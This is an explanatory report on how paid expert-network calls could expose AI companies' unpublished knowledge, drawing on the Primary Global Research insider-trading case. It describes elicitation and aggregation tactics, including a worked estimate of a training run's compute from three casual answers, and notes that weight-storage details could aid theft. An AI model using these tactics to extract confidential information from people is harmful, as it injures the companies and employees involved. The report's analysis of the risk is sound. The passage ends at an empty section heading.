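# Paid Expert Calls as a Route to AI Companies' Unpublished Knowledge

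## How paid expert calls work

An expert network is a firm that finds people with specialist knowledge and arranges paid conversations between them and its clients. The client, most often a consultancy or an investment fund, pays the network and asks the questions. The expert answers for a fee and is often a current or former employee of the company under discussion, or of one of its suppliers or customers. GLG (Gerson Lehrman Group), based in New York, is the largest network, and London-based AlphaSights is one of its main rivals.

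AI companies leave much of what they know unpublished, such as how many chips a training run took, which methods failed and when the next model is due. Engineers, contractors and suppliers each know some of this, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Expert networks are businesses that find such people at short notice. Most documented leaks through paid consulting come from chips, defence and other industries, so claims about AI companies are largely inferred from how expert networks operate.

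### The trade and its clients

Mark Gerson and Thomas Lehrman founded GLG in 1998 to publish industry guidebooks for investors. Customers preferred talking to the experts over reading the guides, and within about a year the firm was selling access to the experts instead. In 2000, a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure helped the business by making it harder for investors to get market-moving news directly from listed companies.

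The early networks worked from fixed lists. *GLG*, a profile by Inex One, which resells access to other networks, describes recruitment at fairs and events and a database not much better than a phone directory. AlphaSights, founded in 2008, had no database and recruited people afresh for each project. Inex One's *AlphaSights* credits LinkedIn's growth with making this work. The change is important for companies with secrets to keep because the pool of possible experts, once limited to people who had signed up to consult, now includes almost anyone with a public work history.

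According to Friberg's *Who uses expert networks?*, around 11,200 firms use expert networks in 2026. Friberg is Inex One's chief executive and has an interest in a large market, but this report has no neutral count to use instead. Consultancies make up about 9% of the firms and 46% of the spending. Financial firms account for 42% and other companies for 12%. If the market is worth $3 billion a year, as Friberg estimates, the average consultancy spends about $1.35 million a year and the average corporate client less than $70,000.

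Much of what clients buy is ordinary research. Harvard D3 describes a private equity firm considering a niche company in an unfamiliar industry and country, where analysts' reports are of limited use. Gerson Lehrman Group's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), the prospectus for a planned stock-market listing, describes a hedge fund that wanted to understand consumer lending before investing in a lender. The fund held ten calls, then commissioned two reports and a survey of more than 120 business owners. During the pandemic, a local government agency spoke to 13 experts about getting protective equipment to first responders. None of this is improper, and investors who understand an industry presumably waste less money in it.

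Some clients also pay for calls to protect themselves from blame. According to a commentary on the prospectus carried by Zawya, a call costs very little compared with a buyout and shows that the buyer did its due diligence.

GLG's sales page, *Expert Calls*, offers clients a primer from a company's former employees on "publicly available information". GLG's prospectus went further, promising expertise that is mostly not on the internet. These offers are compatible because unpublished knowledge is not always confidential. A retired plant manager's sense of why new factories open late, for example, is not written down and does not belong to an employer. But the same manager may also know the opening date of an unannounced factory, and the client reaches both kinds of knowledge through the same conversation.

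Figures for the size of the business come from different years and kinds of source. Friberg (2026), in *Expert Network Client Mapping*, added up the client numbers that networks advertise to get about 19,150 contracts, then corrected for firms that hold several at once. That correction relies largely on Inex One's own conversations with clients. Preqin's *AlphaSights Limited* gives AlphaSights' revenue for 2023. GLG withdrew its listing in March 2022, so the last full year in its prospectus is 2020.

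| | Revenue | Clients | Other measures | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLG | $589.1 million (2020) | More than 3,000 (2026) | 1.2 million experts (2026) | Gerson Lehrman Group; Friberg; Inex One |
| AlphaSights | $487.4 million (2023) | More than 900 (2026) | More than 2,000 staff (2025) | Preqin; Friberg; Inex One |
| Whole industry | About $3 billion (2026 estimate) | About 11,200 (2026 estimate) | More than 120 networks (2026) | Friberg; Friberg |

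### One call from start to finish

Suppose a private equity fund is thinking of buying a firm that makes cooling equipment for AI data centres, and wants to hear from people who have bought such equipment. The fund sends its expert network a brief saying whom it wants to talk to and about what. The brief includes a few qualifying questions, such as which suppliers the person has used and whether they made the buying decision themselves.

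The network searches its database first. GLG's is detailed enough for this sort of request. GLG says that in July 2021 it could identify more than 1,000 experts who had bought Amazon's cloud service and more than 300 who had installed it. If nobody in the database is suitable, staff look for new people on LinkedIn or, in China, on WeChat, and write to them. Rival networks may be writing to the same people, and GLG blamed the volume of such messages for a fall in replies. The message to our buyer of cooling equipment would name a subject and offer a fee, but would probably not name the fund.

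Experts next answer screening questions. Gerson Lehrman Group (GLG) put more than a million of these to its experts in 2020 and received about 10 million answers, which it stores and uses to match later requests. Experts therefore share some information before anyone has agreed to a call. GLG warned investors that experts sometimes include confidential information in their replies, and that its own employees may pass this on to clients in breach of its policies. For example, a buyer who replies that she chose the cooling for a site her employer has not announced has disclosed that the site exists.

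The conflict check depends heavily on the expert's word. She must confirm that her contract and her employer's policies allow outside consulting, and she can list topics that are off limits. GLG requires most employed experts to get their employer's written consent for long projects and speaking engagements, but for ordinary calls it mentions only the expert's own confirmation. GLG also says it verifies each expert's identity against outside data and requires every expert to pass a compliance screening and accept its confidentiality policies before joining a call.

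Under GLG's terms, the expert is an independent contractor. She takes yearly training on confidential information, promises to respect any duties she owes to others, and should end the conversation if it turns to matters those duties cover.

The call usually lasts about an hour, by phone or video. GLG does not take part, though it gives clients tools for monitoring their own staff. The advantage of a call over a survey is that the client can change its questions in response to the answers, so the brief and the screening questions only partly predict what the client will ask. A fund that starts by asking about cooling suppliers may end up asking how fast the expert's employer is adding capacity.

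After the call, the network pays the expert for the minutes used. The client can request written answers to further questions, hire her as an adviser, or pay for a period in which competitors cannot engage her. It can also have the call transcribed and use GLG's software to look for patterns across transcripts of several calls.

### What everyone earns

Subscriptions brought in 90% of GLG's revenue in 2020. GLG pays experts a fixed hourly rate, but its prospectus did not give typical rates. Sacra's *Tegus low-margin transcript strategy*, investor research on a cheaper competitor, Tegus, has the nearest figures. A GLG-style call typically cost the client $800 to $1,200. Tegus charged the client the expert's fee plus the cost of transcription, often $300 to $400 in total, so the expert on such a call received less than that.

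The networks make good profits from the difference. AlphaSights earned $157 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2023, which was about 32% of its revenue by Preqin's figures. GLG's adjusted margin on a similar measure was 22% in 2020.

A few hundred dollars is little to a senior AI engineer, so money may not be the main reason to take a call. Gerson Lehrman Group, which sells access to experts, reports that they also value recognition and the chance to learn from clients. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for people who have spent years on a problem they can rarely discuss outside work.

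### Why a client may stay undisclosed

An undisclosed client is one whose identity the network does not tell the expert. The reason is commercial, because private equity funds and consultancies use calls to examine companies that they, or the firms they advise, may want to buy. If word got out, the price could rise or the deal could collapse. Gerson Lehrman Group lists this among the risks of its business and admits that recruitment messages and project invitations have occasionally revealed confidential information. In the cooling example, a careless invitation could reveal to many people in the industry that the manufacturer was a possible takeover target.

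The network's client may be a consultancy acting for somebody else. In that case, even an expert who knows the consultancy's name does not know who will read the answers, and the network may not know either. A conflict check can compare the expert's employer with the client on the contract, but it cannot easily cover a customer the consultancy has not named.

Honest buyers normally stay anonymous, so an expert who asks who the buyer is and gets no answer has learned very little. This norm would also help a dishonest buyer avoid suspicion.

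### Four terms

Material non-public information is information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade. If a purchasing manager at an AI company tells a hedge fund that the company is about to cancel a large order from a listed chipmaker, the fund holds material non-public information about the chipmaker, even if the AI company itself is not listed. Past insider-trading cases give funds one reason to avoid such information. They also risk losing the ability to trade. According to Gerson Lehrman Group, a fund that merely suspects it has received such information may have to stop trading the shares concerned.

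A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The exact mixture of data in a model's training set, kept on restricted servers and known to a few dozen employees, would probably qualify. A client that trades no shares, such as a competing laboratory, need not worry about trading restrictions when it hears a trade secret, but it is still subject to trade secret law. The prospectus warns that the expert, the network and the client could all face criminal and civil liability. The owner has to discover the disclosure before any of them can be held liable.

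Elicitation means drawing out sensitive information through what seems like ordinary conversation. A caller who wants to know the size of a computing cluster might say that it must have about 20,000 chips, and wait for an engineer who knows the real figure to correct it. Because the caller never asked for the number, the engineer may not notice having disclosed it.

Aggregation means combining individually harmless answers into a finding that no single expert disclosed. Suppose an electrical contractor recalls that the servers in one hall draw 50 megawatts in total, and a supplier mentions that the server model installed there draws 10 kilowatts. Dividing the two figures gives 5,000 servers. Rules that judge each answer separately are poorly suited to catching this, because both answers might pass.

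### Transcript libraries and AI interviewers

Clients who wanted to combine information from many expert calls used to have to arrange and pay for each one. A transcript library, a searchable collection of past calls sold to subscribers, removes most of that work. Tegus built its business on one. According to Sacra, it offered cheap calls on condition that they were transcribed, then sold subscriptions to the transcripts. In June 2024, the market-research platform AlphaSense agreed to buy Tegus for $930 million (SiliconANGLE, *AlphaSense raises $650M at $4B valuation, agrees to acquire rival Tegus*, 2024).

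The older networks now have libraries too, though on different terms. GLG says it never publishes transcripts of its clients' one-to-one calls. Its library of more than 20,000 transcripts draws on interviews by its own staff and on events. AlphaSights has a library called AlphaNow, which began adding hundreds of items a week in September 2025, according to Inex One. How many people see an expert's answer therefore depends a good deal on the network. An answer given on a private call may stay with one fund, while thousands of subscribers can find an answer in a library years later, including some whom the expert would have refused to speak to.

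AI tools can now find expert-call transcripts for readers. In July, GLG (2026) announced a connector that brings its expert research into the AI tools its clients already use, and it says its transcripts are also available through Bloomberg's conversational AI service. A subscriber could ask such a tool to gather every remark about one company's suppliers and list the points on which those remarks agree. No published case shows anyone doing this to an AI company, but it takes no special skill. Transcript libraries do have advantages for the companies discussed in them. GLG says that trained staff screen its transcripts, and a published transcript leaves evidence that a company's lawyers can find, unlike an unrecorded call.

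AI has also begun to conduct the calls, so the client and the expert don't have to find a time when both are free. In October 2025, Guidepoint, another large network, introduced a system that can hold dozens of interviews at once without the client attending (Guidepoint, 2025). GLG followed in August 2026 with one that works in 10 languages. The client writes a discussion guide, and the AI follows it, asks follow-up questions, and can collect both multiple-choice and open-ended answers (Integrity Research, *GLG Launches AI-Moderated Calls*).

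Asking forty people the same question used to take forty hours of an analyst's time. An AI interviewer saves most of that time, so the main expense is the forty fees. The replies are also easier to compare and combine because everyone answers the same question. On the other hand, AI interviews are easier to supervise than an hour-long call between a human interviewer and a talkative engineer. A compliance officer can read a written guide before the first interview starts, and GLG says that its interviewer keeps strictly to the topic.

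## What a call could reveal about an AI company

An hour of conversation comes to perhaps 9,000 words. That is enough to convey a budget, a launch date or the gist of a training method, but not anything the client would need an exact copy of. An employee could not pass on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because no employee knows them by heart and reading out a trillion of them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. An engineer also cannot dictate the source code of a whole training system, but can explain in two minutes the idea that makes it fast, and a competent team could then write its own version.

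### What employees and suppliers can pass on

Finances are the easiest subject to cover in a call, because a finance manager remembers roughly what the company spent on computing and what its largest customers pay, and can give each answer in one sentence. GLG advertises calls with someone who, from August 2024 to August 2025, was head of corporate finance and strategy at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The profile lists compute and infrastructure spending among its topics, though GLG seems to use the same stock wording for many experts. The profile shows that clients can book such a person, but it is not evidence that the expert has disclosed anything confidential.

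Financial figures also go out of date quickly at a fast-growing company. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of a public interview with Anthropic's finance chief, reports that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A client who had paid for a revenue figure from the previous August would have had older information than the public interview provided.

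Chip supply and data-centre plans are hard to keep secret because utilities, builders, chip vendors and cloud companies each know part of them. Converge Digest has published an inventory of Anthropic's agreements by supplier, including up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon Web Services. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* relays a press report that the company was internally discussing at least 10 gigawatts, so journalists learned of those discussions without an expert network. A call can still reveal details that announcements leave out, such as a six-month construction delay.

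A rival would probably gain most from a call about research. The broad outlines of this work are also often public. In Sequoia Capital's free interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the founder of a chip research firm discusses how OpenAI's sparser models and Anthropic's denser ones lead the two companies towards different hardware. (A sparser model uses a smaller share of its network for each piece of text.) OpenAI's former head of research discusses the direction of the field in another free Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. But outsiders don't know the details, which include the proportions in which a lab mixes its data, the settings that keep a large training run stable, and the things it tried and dropped.

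Suppliers have some of that detail. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, a podcast interview with the head of Labelbox, describes the firm as a supplier of training data to all the top Western AI labs. A project manager at a supplier like that could know what several competitors were ordering. If two labs switched from buying general conversations to buying worked chemistry problems, the change would reveal a good deal about their next models, and the manager could describe it without having seen either lab's code.

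Release plans are short enough to reveal by accident. An engineer who says that the whole team worked weekends until the end of March has more or less given a launch date. Investors care because a launch can move the shares of listed partners and competitors, but the information is worthless to them once the company announces the launch.

An employee could reveal how a lab protects its models' weights, including which systems hold them, how many people can copy them and whether anybody reviews the access logs. Nobody could read out the weights themselves on a call, but these details could help someone steal them. An investor might reasonably ask whether a lab has had a serious breach, but would have little use for the layout of its storage system, so a question about that ought to make an expert suspicious.

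Some information about who works on what at AI companies is public. Construction Digital's *Why has Anthropic Hired Google Leader in Data Centre Push?* names several of the people building Anthropic's data centres. A call could reveal details that job titles leave out, for example that four senior researchers have moved to an unannounced project.

### Why a failed experiment can be worth as much as a success

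Rivals can study what worked at a lab because the lab sells it, but labs have much less reason to publish what failed. Suppose a lab plans to spend $50 million training a model with a new method, and a competitor's former employee mentions that her team tried the method and it stopped working above a certain model size. If she is right and the method would have failed again, her remark saves the lab about $50 million and a few months. Hearing that the method worked would have saved it much less, because it already planned to try it.

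How useful it is to hear about a failure, compared with a success, depends on how many methods are left to try. If exactly one of two methods works, hearing that the first failed also reveals that the second works. If one of ten works, a lab testing them one at a time in random order can expect 4.5 failures before finding it. Learning which method works avoids all 4.5, but ruling out one that doesn't work avoids only half a failure, because the lab can still expect four failures among the remaining nine. Hearing about a single failure is therefore as useful as hearing about a success when few methods are left or when the listener was about to commit to the wrong one. A researcher who stayed for the whole programme could name all nine methods that failed, which is as useful as naming the one that works.

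Failures are also easier to misread than successes. A method that failed because of a software bug or older chips may work well elsewhere, so a rival that relies on the expert's account could drop a good idea.

### Three answers and one multiplication

Aggregation works particularly well on training runs, because the total computing in a run is simply the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak they reached, and the length of the run. Rivals want the total because it helps them judge whether a lab got a better model by spending more or by finding a better method.

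In an invented example, a client speaks to three experts about the same lab. A data-centre technician says that the training cluster had 20,000 chips. A former project manager, complaining about a lost summer, says that the run took 90 days. An engineer is proud of having raised utilisation to 40%, meaning that the chips did 40% of the arithmetic they could do in theory. The client already knows the chip model and looks up its peak speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, on the maker's specification sheet. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the sum is:

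20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

| What the client knows | What the client can work out |
|---|---|
| Chip count and public peak speed | The cluster can do at most 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second |
| The above, plus 90 days | The run used at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations |
| The above, plus a guess of 30–50% utilisation | The run used about 4.7–7.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| The above, with utilisation known to be 40% | The run used about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations |

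The engineer's answer adds the least, because a client who never reached her could guess 30–50% and still be within 25% of the right total. The client needs both the chip count and the length of the run to make any estimate, yet those two answers sound the most like small talk.

The first two answers also give a rough cost. Running 20,000 chips for 90 days uses 43.2 million chip-hours, which comes to about $86 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A fourth expert could add the size of the model. Suppose somebody from the data team says that it trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so the model would have about 690 billion parameters. (For a sparse model, that counts only the parameters in use for each token.)

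The calculation is easy to get wrong because "utilisation" has more than one meaning, and an expert may not say which one she means. An episode of the podcast Latent Space mentions 95% utilisation as a level that Google would have considered an outage. That figure is presumably the share of chips in use, because large training runs come nowhere near 95% of their chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic speed. A client who put 95% into the formula above would get a total 2.4 times too high.

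Getting the chip generation wrong is even worse. Google's seventh-generation in-house AI chip (TPU) has about ten times the peak speed of one fifth-generation version, according to figures in an investor newsletter's study, *The chip made for the AI inference era* (UncoverAlpha, 2025). A client who has the right chip count but the wrong generation could estimate computing power at several times too much or too little.

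Developers of freely downloadable models sometimes publish their chip-hours or total compute, in which case three calls would only confirm a public number. More often, only some of the figures needed for the calculation are public. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 were trained and run mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In 2026, Anthropic took the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, which BTW Media puts at 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. But Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the specific model workloads were not disclosed. An outsider therefore knows the site's size, but a client would need calls to learn how many of its chips worked on one model and for how many days.

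### What clients already buy

Investors want to talk to people in AI. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, quotes GLG's chief executive, Gemma Postlethwaite, as saying that "anybody who knows anything about AI" is in high demand. GLG sells access to such people and so has an interest in making demand look strong, but its competitors' offerings also suggest that it is.

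In Asplund's interview *Engineering leader at Tegus on building a data platform for expert interviews*, a former engineering leader at Tegus, the transcript company, says AI tools have made public information so easy for everyone to find that it no longer gives investors an edge. As a result, the former leader says, unwritten knowledge has become more valuable.

The titles of published interviews give some idea of what a call could reveal. GLG's *Expert Content* lists a transcript on the economics of AI capacity at Microsoft's cloud business, with a former director of infrastructure there, and one on Nvidia's plans, with a former senior director of data-centre product architecture at the company. A third, from a client roundtable on the market for custom chips, features a former director of cloud infrastructure and silicon at Google. The same page offers aggregation as an ordinary product,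 in "Mosaic primers" that each combine several experts' conversations into one document and trace every data point to the person who gave it. The tracing should make a primer easier to check for confidential material than a client's private notes.

GLG also sells clients a way to combine experts' answers over time. Its *AI-Moderated Calls* proposes asking experts the same questions every quarter so that clients can compare the answers. If a supplier says in March that business is steady and in June that the factory has added a night shift, the client can infer a large order that the supplier never mentioned.

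In Practise, which publishes interviews with industry executives, covers the labs more directly. Its catalogue includes *NVIDIA, Trainium, Claude Training & Inference Demand* (2025), an interview held that November, and *Amazon AWS and Anthropic* (2026). *OpenAI vs Anthropic* (2026) gives a customer's view of choosing between the two labs, and *AWS* (2026) covers the costs of Amazon's cloud. The listings hide the experts' identities from non-subscribers. They show that people talk to investors about how much computing Claude needs, but not that anyone broke a confidence.

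The published content of expert calls can be tame. In July 2025, AlphaSense (2025) posted a summary of an interview with an "industry expert" about OpenAI. The most striking claim was that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription often carries a gross margin of 90–95%. The expert also said that even heavy users typically generate only $1–2 of usage at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Subtracting that usage from the $20 fee gives exactly the claimed margin, so the figure may be only a guess about usage combined with a public price list.

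The interviews quoted by UncoverAlpha include other details that Google might have preferred to keep private. The newsletter says that Google does not reveal how its chips perform against Nvidia's, and it fills the gap partly with AlphaSense interviews. A former unit head at Google said that the sixth-generation chip was 60–65% more efficient than graphics chips, compared with 40–45% for earlier generations. An employee of AMD, a competing chipmaker, said that Google now designs the chip's logic and its design partner, Broadcom, handles only the physical layout. Anyone who reads the newsletter can now see these answers without paying for a call.

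This example is the closest of these to a leak from an AI company, but it is still ambiguous. The newsletter does not show that any of the figures were secret. Another former Google employee, who put the advantage at between 25% and nearly double, said they were looking at published numbers.

### Impostors and stale experts

High demand also attracts people who have no real knowledge to sell. According to Hoffman, expert networks are adding identity checks, further screening and questions designed to trip up AI avatars. *AI正在批量制造“幽灵”* (小金牙, 2026), a Chinese article on false identities made with AI, describes a hiring case that suggests such checks are justified. An applicant to Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, passed a technical interview run by engineers and vanished when Arena was ready to make an offer. Arena came to suspect that AI had produced the whole identity, from the CV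 to the interview.

If an impostor can fool engineers at an AI company, fooling a fund manager for an hour should be easier. Seeing the expert's face no longer rules out an impostor. The AI company Tavus says that 48% of the people who spoke to its video model took it for a human, though Neely (2026), in *Tavus and face-to-face AI*, notes that this figure comes from Tavus itself, not from an independent test.

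Real people with invented expertise may be a bigger problem than avatars. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, has banned hundreds of PR agencies, executives and supposed experts. Some appeared not to exist, while others gave opinions outside their field (Waugh, 2026, *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*). An expert network knows more about its experts than a journalist on a deadline does, but those experts face a similar temptation to speak outside their field. Somebody who spent two years on a lab's sales team can read up on training methods the night before a call, or ask a chatbot during it.

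Impostors give an AI company some protection because they have no secrets to leak. They also make estimates combined from several calls unreliable. If the technician in the compute example had been a fraud who said 40,000 chips, the client's total would have doubled, and the client could not have spotted the mistake from the multiplication alone. Clients usually deal with this by asking several people the same question, but that works less well when two impostors have consulted the same chatbot, because their answers will agree.

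But even genuine experts' knowledge of a company stops when they leave. The former Google unit head's figures date from November 2024, a year before UncoverAlpha printed them. UncoverAlpha notes that the comparison was probably with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which both companies had since moved beyond. Transcript libraries can add a further delay. GLG, for example, adds transcripts of its client roundtables only after a brief embargo.

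Some of what an expert knows stays useful longer than the rest. A revenue figure may be useful for a quarter. A list of methods that failed for basic mathematical reasons could be useful for years, and so could a description of how a lab organises access to its most valuable files, unless the lab changes that system. The time since an expert left the company therefore matters less to a patient rival than to a trader.

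### Why a leak might never become public

None of these interviews and listings documents an AI lab losing a trade secret through an expert call. The better-documented leaks involve other companies, including chipmakers. The lack of a documented case at an AI lab is weak evidence about how often AI companies leak, because most such leaks would be very hard to detect.

In the compute example, no expert disclosed the total, so each could honestly deny revealing it. The lab would have to learn of three separate calls and then guess what the client did with the answers. Regulators looking for insider trading can start from a suspicious trade and work backwards, but a rival that cancels an experiment that would have failed makes no trade for anyone to trace. Even a lab that found out might prefer to dismiss the employee or settle, since suing would draw attention to the secret and to the lab's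 failure to keep it.

There are equally good reasons to think such leaks are rare. A rival that wants an engineer's knowledge can hire the engineer and get years of work instead of an hour of talk. Well-paid staff would be risking their careers for a few hundred dollars. The networks' controls may also stop some disclosures. AlphaSense says it screens, monitors and reviews every expert call for material non-public information and has more than 75 compliance staff. The public record would contain no cases if these incentives and controls prevented leaks, but also if leaks were common and nobody noticed them. The networks' internal records of calls that compliance staff interrupted would be more informative, particularly if they showed what the client had just asked.

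## What court cases show about leaks through paid calls

The fullest public record of secrets leaking through an expert network comes from the case of Primary Global Research (PGR), a small firm in Mountain View, California. Between 2006 and 2010, people it paid as experts told hedge funds the unpublished results, orders and product plans of chip, phone and computer makers. Nobody charged in the case worked at an AI lab. But AMD and Nvidia, two of the companies whose figures leaked, now make AI chips, and investors ask similar questions about the labs that buy those chips.

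The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sued six people connected with PGR in February 2011. Most of the detail about individual calls comes from the SEC's *Complaint*, which gives only the SEC's side. At least five of the six pleaded guilty or lost at trial in parallel criminal cases. Their convictions establish that they took part in the scheme but don't confirm every figure in the complaint.

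### What the experts disclosed

The SEC alleged that Mark Longoria, a supply chain manager at AMD, gave PGR's clients sales figures from his own work, along with the company's quarterly revenue and profit margins before AMD published them. He didn't need the revenue and margins for his job, and according to an SEC statement reprinted in Hedgeweek's *SEC obtains final judgments on consent against Mark Anthony Longoria*, he paid a friend in AMD's finance department for them. A conflict check that covers only the expert's own job would miss this. An AI lab that restricts its training results to a small team has the same weakness, because someone on the team may talk to a colleague who takes paid calls.

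On 21 July 2009, Longoria spoke for ten minutes to a portfolio manager whose fund had bought more than a million AMD shares in the previous two weeks. The fund sold 340,700 shares that day. After the market closed, AMD announced a quarterly loss of $330 million, and its shares had fallen 13% by the next day's close. The SEC estimated that the fund avoided a loss of at least $140,000.

Longoria pleaded guilty in 2011, but the facts behind his plea are narrower than the SEC's allegation that he disclosed revenue and margins from 2007 on. The Department of Justice's *Former Technology Company Insiders Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court For Insider Trading* (2013), which draws on the plea proceedings, mentions revenue and margins for two quarters of 2009. It also says that he routinely gave out average prices and sales for all of AMD's product lines, and that one New York hedge fund made about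 $2 million from his information.

Daniel DeVore bought parts for Dell. He told clients how many hard drives Dell was ordering from Seagate and Western Digital, what it was paying, and how much Dell itself expected to sell. Dell had marked this information confidential. Dell was a key customer of both drive makers, so clients could use his answers to trade in the drive makers' securities. The SEC alleged that one fund made at least $500,000 this way. DeVore pleaded guilty on 10 December 2010, ABC7 New York reported.

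Walter Shimoon worked for Flextronics, a contract manufacturer that made parts for Apple. On 1 October 2009, according to the SEC, he told a caller how many iPhones Apple had sold in the previous quarter and how many it expected to sell in the next. He also said that the following year's iPhone would have two cameras, and that Apple was developing a product code-named K48. This was the iPad, which Apple announced nearly four months later. The product was so secret at the time that Apple could fire employees for discussing it with anyone who didn't already know about it.

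Apple's non-disclosure agreements with Flextronics covered all of this. They gave Apple grounds for complaint afterwards but didn't stop Shimoon from talking. An AI lab likewise depends on staff it can't supervise at its data-centre builders, chip designers and data suppliers.

Shimoon pleaded guilty in July 2011. According to the Department of Justice, one of the people to whom he revealed the two cameras only claimed to represent a PGR client and was actually a witness cooperating with investigators. Shimoon evidently couldn't tell the difference, and he would presumably have had as much trouble recognising a caller who was working for a competitor or a foreign government.

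Winifred Jiau was a different kind of expert because she sold information from her contacts inside technology companies. PGR offered her to only a few clients. In late May 2008, according to the SEC, she told two fund managers that the chipmaker Marvell would report quarterly revenue of $804 million, a gross margin of 51.6% and earnings of $0.11 a share. On 29 May, Marvell reported $804 million, 52% and $0.11. Its shares rose 23% the next day.

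The SEC (2012) alleged that one of the managers, Samir Barai, made more than $850,000 from the tip. The other, Noah Freeman, passed it to Donald Longueuil, whose firm bought more than 800,000 Marvell shares and made over $2.5 million. All three men later pleaded guilty to insider-trading charges.

According to Midpage's summary of Jiau's appeal, *United States v. Jiau* (2013), one of her sources worked at Marvell and another at Nvidia. Neither company could have protected itself by forbidding its staff to join expert networks, because Jiau, who took the calls, was not on the staff of either.

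The account of the leak at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, is much less detailed. SEC Actions' *This Week in Securities Litigation (December 17, 2010)* (2010) reports that prosecutors charged Manosha Karunatilaka, a former TSMC account manager, with wire fraud and conspiracy in the same criminal complaint as Longoria and Shimoon. An account manager at a chip factory would know what its customers had ordered, but the charge alone is not evidence of what he disclosed.

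### How the network's staff took part

PGR's website said that its experts were forbidden to disclose confidential information, but according to the SEC, PGR's staff looked for experts who would disclose it. Bob Nguyen, who handled PGR's technology experts, allegedly met candidates to judge whether they had inside information and would share it. He assured them that nobody would monitor or record their calls, and offered to let them use a pseudonym. Once they joined, he kept detailed notes on what each of them knew and sent clients to whoever had the information they wanted.

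The SEC alleged that James Fleishman, the vice president of sales, tried to win customers by setting up trial calls with the most popular experts, including Longoria and DeVore.

The two men's quoted emails are stronger evidence of their motives than the SEC's description. In March 2008, Fleishman asked which experts were good for "fast money", by which he meant "get info and trade on it that day". Nguyen suggested Longoria. He wrote of some others that "after some repeated calls they might open up to giving more details", because most people would not feel comfortable going that far on a first call. If he was right, a single call is a poor test of an expert's discretion, and a network that checks for conflicts only before the first call will miss the riskiest calls.

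Some clients received inside information without speaking to an expert. In March 2009, DeVore gave Nguyen figures for Dell's forecasts and its purchases of drives. Nguyen emailed them to Fleishman with "handle w/care" in the subject line, and Fleishman forwarded them to several clients. Nguyen also posted his summaries of conversations with Shimoon on PGR's client website, which made the site an early, basic version of today's transcript libraries.

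On 5 November 2009, Shimoon told Nguyen that Apple planned to double its phone production in 2010. He expected this to help OmniVision, which supplied Apple with cameras. Nguyen posted a summary the next day, and Fleishman emailed the link to clients, one of whom booked a call. That client's fund began buying OmniVision shares the day after the call and acquired more than 512,000. Rumours about demand for iPhone parts then pushed up the price, and the fund sold at a profit of about $783,000. The information had come from Apple through a Flextronics employee, and the fund used it to trade shares in a third company.

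A criminal court sentenced Fleishman to 30 months in prison, according to the SEC (2012), which also barred him from the securities industry. The case is limited evidence about other networks because PGR's own staff, including Fleishman, helped with the leaks. PGR also had far less to lose from a scandal than most networks do. It took in about $18 million over three years, a small fraction of what GLG now earns in one.

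### Payments, sentences and Jiau's appeal

PGR paid its experts between $150 and $1,000 an hour. Longoria charged $300 an hour. Jiau had something closer to a retainer, at about $10,000 a month in 2008. According to the SEC (2011), DeVore received about $145,000 in total.

The official figures for Shimoon's pay differ, and they cover slightly different periods. The SEC's complaint gives $13,600, while prosecutors quoted by the San Diego Reader in 2010 said more than $22,000. By his sentencing in 2013, the figure was about $18,000. That amount fits his sentence best, because he forfeited $45,500, which is exactly $18,000 plus the $27,500 he earned from another buyer.

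Jiau went to trial, and a jury convicted her of conspiracy and insider trading. On appeal, she challenged the use of recorded calls as evidence. A conviction also requires that the sources gained something from their disclosures, and she argued that hers had not. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected both arguments and upheld her conviction in October 2013, according to FindLaw's *US v. Jiau* (2013).

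| Expert | Position | Paid by PGR | Criminal outcome | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Longoria | Supply chain manager, AMD | $178,850 (2006–2010) | Guilty plea; time served and $170,000 forfeiture | Hedgeweek; Department of Justice |
| Daniel DeVore | Global supply manager, Dell | About $145,000 (2008–2010) | Guilty plea | SEC; ABC7 New York |
| Walter Shimoon | Business development, Flextronics | About $18,000 (2008–2010) | Guilty plea; time served and $45,500 forfeiture | Department of Justice |
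| Winifred Jiau | Consultant with contacts at chipmakers | More than $200,000 (2006–2008) | Jury conviction, upheld on appeal; 48 months in prison and more than $3 million forfeiture | SEC; SEC; FindLaw |

At $300 an hour, Longoria's total comes to nearly 600 hours of conversation. From January 2008 to March 2010, the calls gave him a second income of over $130,000, or about $4,800 a month. That would be small for a senior researcher at an AI lab, but it would matter more to a data-centre technician or a project manager at a supplier. The two most important numbers in the previous section's compute estimate required only sources like these.

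The experts earned far less than the people who traded. Shimoon received about $18,000 from PGR over roughly two years, while one fund made about $1.4 million on OmniVision and Flextronics shares after speaking to him. (The SEC inferred from the timing that the Flextronics trade was connected to Shimoon, and didn't say what he told the fund about Flextronics.) PGR paid experts for their time, so their fees had little to do with what the information was worth. A rival lab could probably buy a valuable answer at the normal hourly rate.

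### Martoma and the conversations outside GLG

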